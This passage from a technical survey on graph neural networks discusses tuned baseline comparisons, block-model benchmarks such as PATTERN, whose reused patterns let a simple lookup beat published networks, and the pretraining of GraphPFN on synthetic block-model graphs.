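For Roman-Empire, the near-zero κ holds only if the links spread evenly over the other 17 classes. Grammar makes that unlikely. For example, articles tend to precede nouns. It may well be that the links are informative but the plain GCN cannot use them.

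### What tuned benchmarks show

Luo, Shi and Wu (2024), in *Classic GNNs are Strong Baselines*, retuned three older networks, the GCN, the graph attention network and GraphSAGE, and compared them with graph transformers, many of which let a node attend to distant nodes as well as its neighbours. On 17 of the 18 datasets, including five of the six heterophilic graphs, one of the three older networks ranked first. Many of the newer designs' published leads evidently came from poorly tuned baselines.

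A 2026 comparison by Eremeev and colleagues suggests much the same. On 13 datasets with 10% of the labels, they tuned the older networks extensively, gave them residual connections, normalisation and extra nonlinear layers, and included a transformer whose attention covers only direct neighbours. The transformer beat the GCN on 7 of the 13 datasets, about as many as expected by chance, and the attention network beat the GCN on 8. On Pubmed, the GCN got 85.5% and the transformer 85.0%. On Amazon-ratings, they got 41.4% and 41.6%.

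LightGBM, a standard non-neural method for tabular data that combines many decision trees, beat the tuned GCN on six of the eight industrial graphs. Its inputs were each node's own features and summaries of its neighbours' features.

The most specific evidence on depth comes from Mao and colleagues, who compared a GCN with GCNII, GPR-GNN and the approximate version of PPNP, which all reach further into the graph. The deeper networks gained mainly on the minority nodes and lost slightly on the majority. When Mao and colleagues measured homophily over longer distances, the minority nodes were also more similar to the training nodes. In the five-node example of belief propagation, two labelled nodes further away similarly outweighed a misleading neighbour.

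These benchmark results agree with the theory, which predicts that on the CSBM nonlinear layers add little, attention helps mostly when the features already suffice, and residual connections keep added depth from hurting performance. But the results would look much the same if the CSBM were irrelevant and the networks were just flexible enough to fit similar functions, so a tie between two architectures is weak evidence for any particular explanation.

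A sharper test would estimate D, γ and ζ on each graph and predict which network wins, and by how much, before training them. The table of κ values is a crude version of this test, and its predicted magnitudes are poor. The sampling test of Luan and colleagues predicts the winner well, but it does not depend on the CSBM being true.

### Block models as test data

When real graphs are too complicated for the theory, benchmarks can instead use graphs generated from the theory's models. GraphWorld, a 2022 benchmark by Palowitch and colleagues, generates graphs from variants of the CSBM over a wide range of settings, so that comparisons between networks don't depend on a handful of datasets. Lee and colleagues point out that such generators control how strongly the classes shape the features and the links, but not how the features and links depend on each other. The generators therefore leave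 out the dependence whose removal raised accuracy by 4 points on homophilic graphs.

PATTERN is an older and more popular benchmark, and at least 37 papers from 2024 to 2026 report results on it. Each of its graphs is a block model with five blocks and a small planted random graph, the pattern, whose nodes the network has to find. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026), in *PATTERN Can Be Solved from Memory*, found that the generator drew only 100 patterns and reused them in the training, validation and test graphs. Their program, which extracts the patterns using the training labels and searches for copies in the test graphs, beat every published network without fitting anything.

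They then drew new graphs with new patterns and retrained five published networks. The table gives accuracy averaged over the two classes, so guessing scores 50%. The pattern-blind predictor approximates the Bayes-optimal classifier for someone who knows how the generator works but not which patterns it drew.

| Method | Official test graphs | New patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup of the training patterns | 96.6% | 50.6% |
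| PPGT | 90.7% | 82.4% |
| GRASS | 90.4% | 81.9% |
| CKGConv | 88.5% | 84.5% |
| GRIT | 87.2% | 85.7% |
| GatedGCN-PE | 86.7% | 86.2% |
| Pattern-blind predictor | 86.8% | 86.4% |
| Logistic regression on two-hop statistics | 86.6% | 86.3% |

The five networks nearly reverse their order between the official test and new patterns. The two best become the two worst, and the simple message-passing network GatedGCN-PE moves from last to first. Logistic regression on a few numbers about each node's surroundings beats every run of all five networks. A node's number of links and the size of its graph are alone enough for 85.2% on the official test.

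When Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi trained CKGConv with a different pattern in every training and validation graph, it lost its advantage and scored about as well as the pattern-blind predictor on both kinds of test. The gap therefore comes from the reuse of patterns, not from a general weakness on new graphs. Finding a familiar pattern in a new graph is a legitimate task, and the one PATTERN's designers described, but a high score on it is not evidence that a network can detect structure it has not seen.

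Because PATTERN is synthetic, one can estimate the best possible accuracy and notice when a network's score is suspiciously high. On CLUSTER, another benchmark of block-model graphs, inference with the generator's parameters scored 82.3%, against 81.6% for the best published network, leaving little room for improvement.

Unequal class sizes also cause trouble in this experiment. The predictor labels a node as part of the pattern when the node's probability of belonging to it exceeds the pattern's share of all nodes. Using the usual threshold of one half instead lowers the predictor's score on the official test from 86.8% to 81.1%.

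### Block models as training data

Eremeev and colleagues built GraphPFN, a network that learns from synthetic graphs and then classifies nodes in real ones, with no need for further training on them. It is a prior-data fitted network, a model trained on a huge number of artificial datasets until it can predict the missing labels of a new one in a single pass, with the known labels as part of its input. They started from LimiX, a model of this kind for ordinary tables, added layers in which nodes attend to their neighbours, and trained only these layers, using 1.6 million synthetic graphs.

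Their generator overlays several block models, so that the groups overlap, and then adds many nodes that each have few links. This addresses two of the assumptions that real graphs break, namely that nodes have similar numbers of links and that they divide into a single set of separate groups.

Without any training on the target graph, GraphPFN beat the tuned GCN on 11 of the 13 real datasets, for example by 90.5% to 85.5% on Pubmed. After further training on each graph, it was the best method on 11 of the 13.

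Much of the advantage over the GCN comes from LimiX rather than the block models. With hand-made summaries of each node's neighbourhood as extra columns, and no training on graphs, LimiX also beat the GCN on 11 of the 13. Pretraining on the synthetic graphs does help when the model is trained further on the target graph. Starting from random neighbour-attention layers instead of the pretrained ones gave worse results on all eight industrial graphs, with 51.6 against 62.8 on Tolokers.

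Eremeev and colleagues also repeated the pretraining with simpler random graphs. The Tolokers scores below are average precision, which measures how well a model ranks the rarer class above the other. The scores for the shop products, where the task is to predict a number, are the percentage of variance explained.

| Graphs used in pretraining | Tolokers | Shop products |
|---|---|---|
| Links completely at random | 54.7 | 70.6 |
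| Uneven numbers of links, no planted groups | 58.2 | 70.9 |
| Block model with uneven numbers of links | 61.7 | 78.2 |
| Their own generator | 61.0 | 77.3 |

The block model whose nodes have uneven numbers of links beat completely random links on all eight industrial graphs, and it beat the more elaborate generator on six. Most differences between the block model and that generator are small, and repeating the pretraining with another random seed shifts the results by 0.3 to 0.7 points. Planted groups clearly help, but the extra realism of overlapping groups has not yet improved results. The generator also does not cover road networks, as Eremeev and colleagues acknowledge, and the choice of random graph made little difference on those networks.

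These graphs differ from a CSBM, however, because their labels come from a randomly initialised neural network rather than from the planted groups. The network produces both the labels and the features by mixing random inputs with those of neighbouring nodes, to a degree that varies between datasets. In half of the synthetic classification tasks the homophily score is at most 0.01, so links give almost no direct information about the class. The success of the pretraining is evidence that block models imitate the links of real graphs well enough to be useful, but it does not test the assumption behind the CSBM's error formulas that one set of classes generates both the links and the features.
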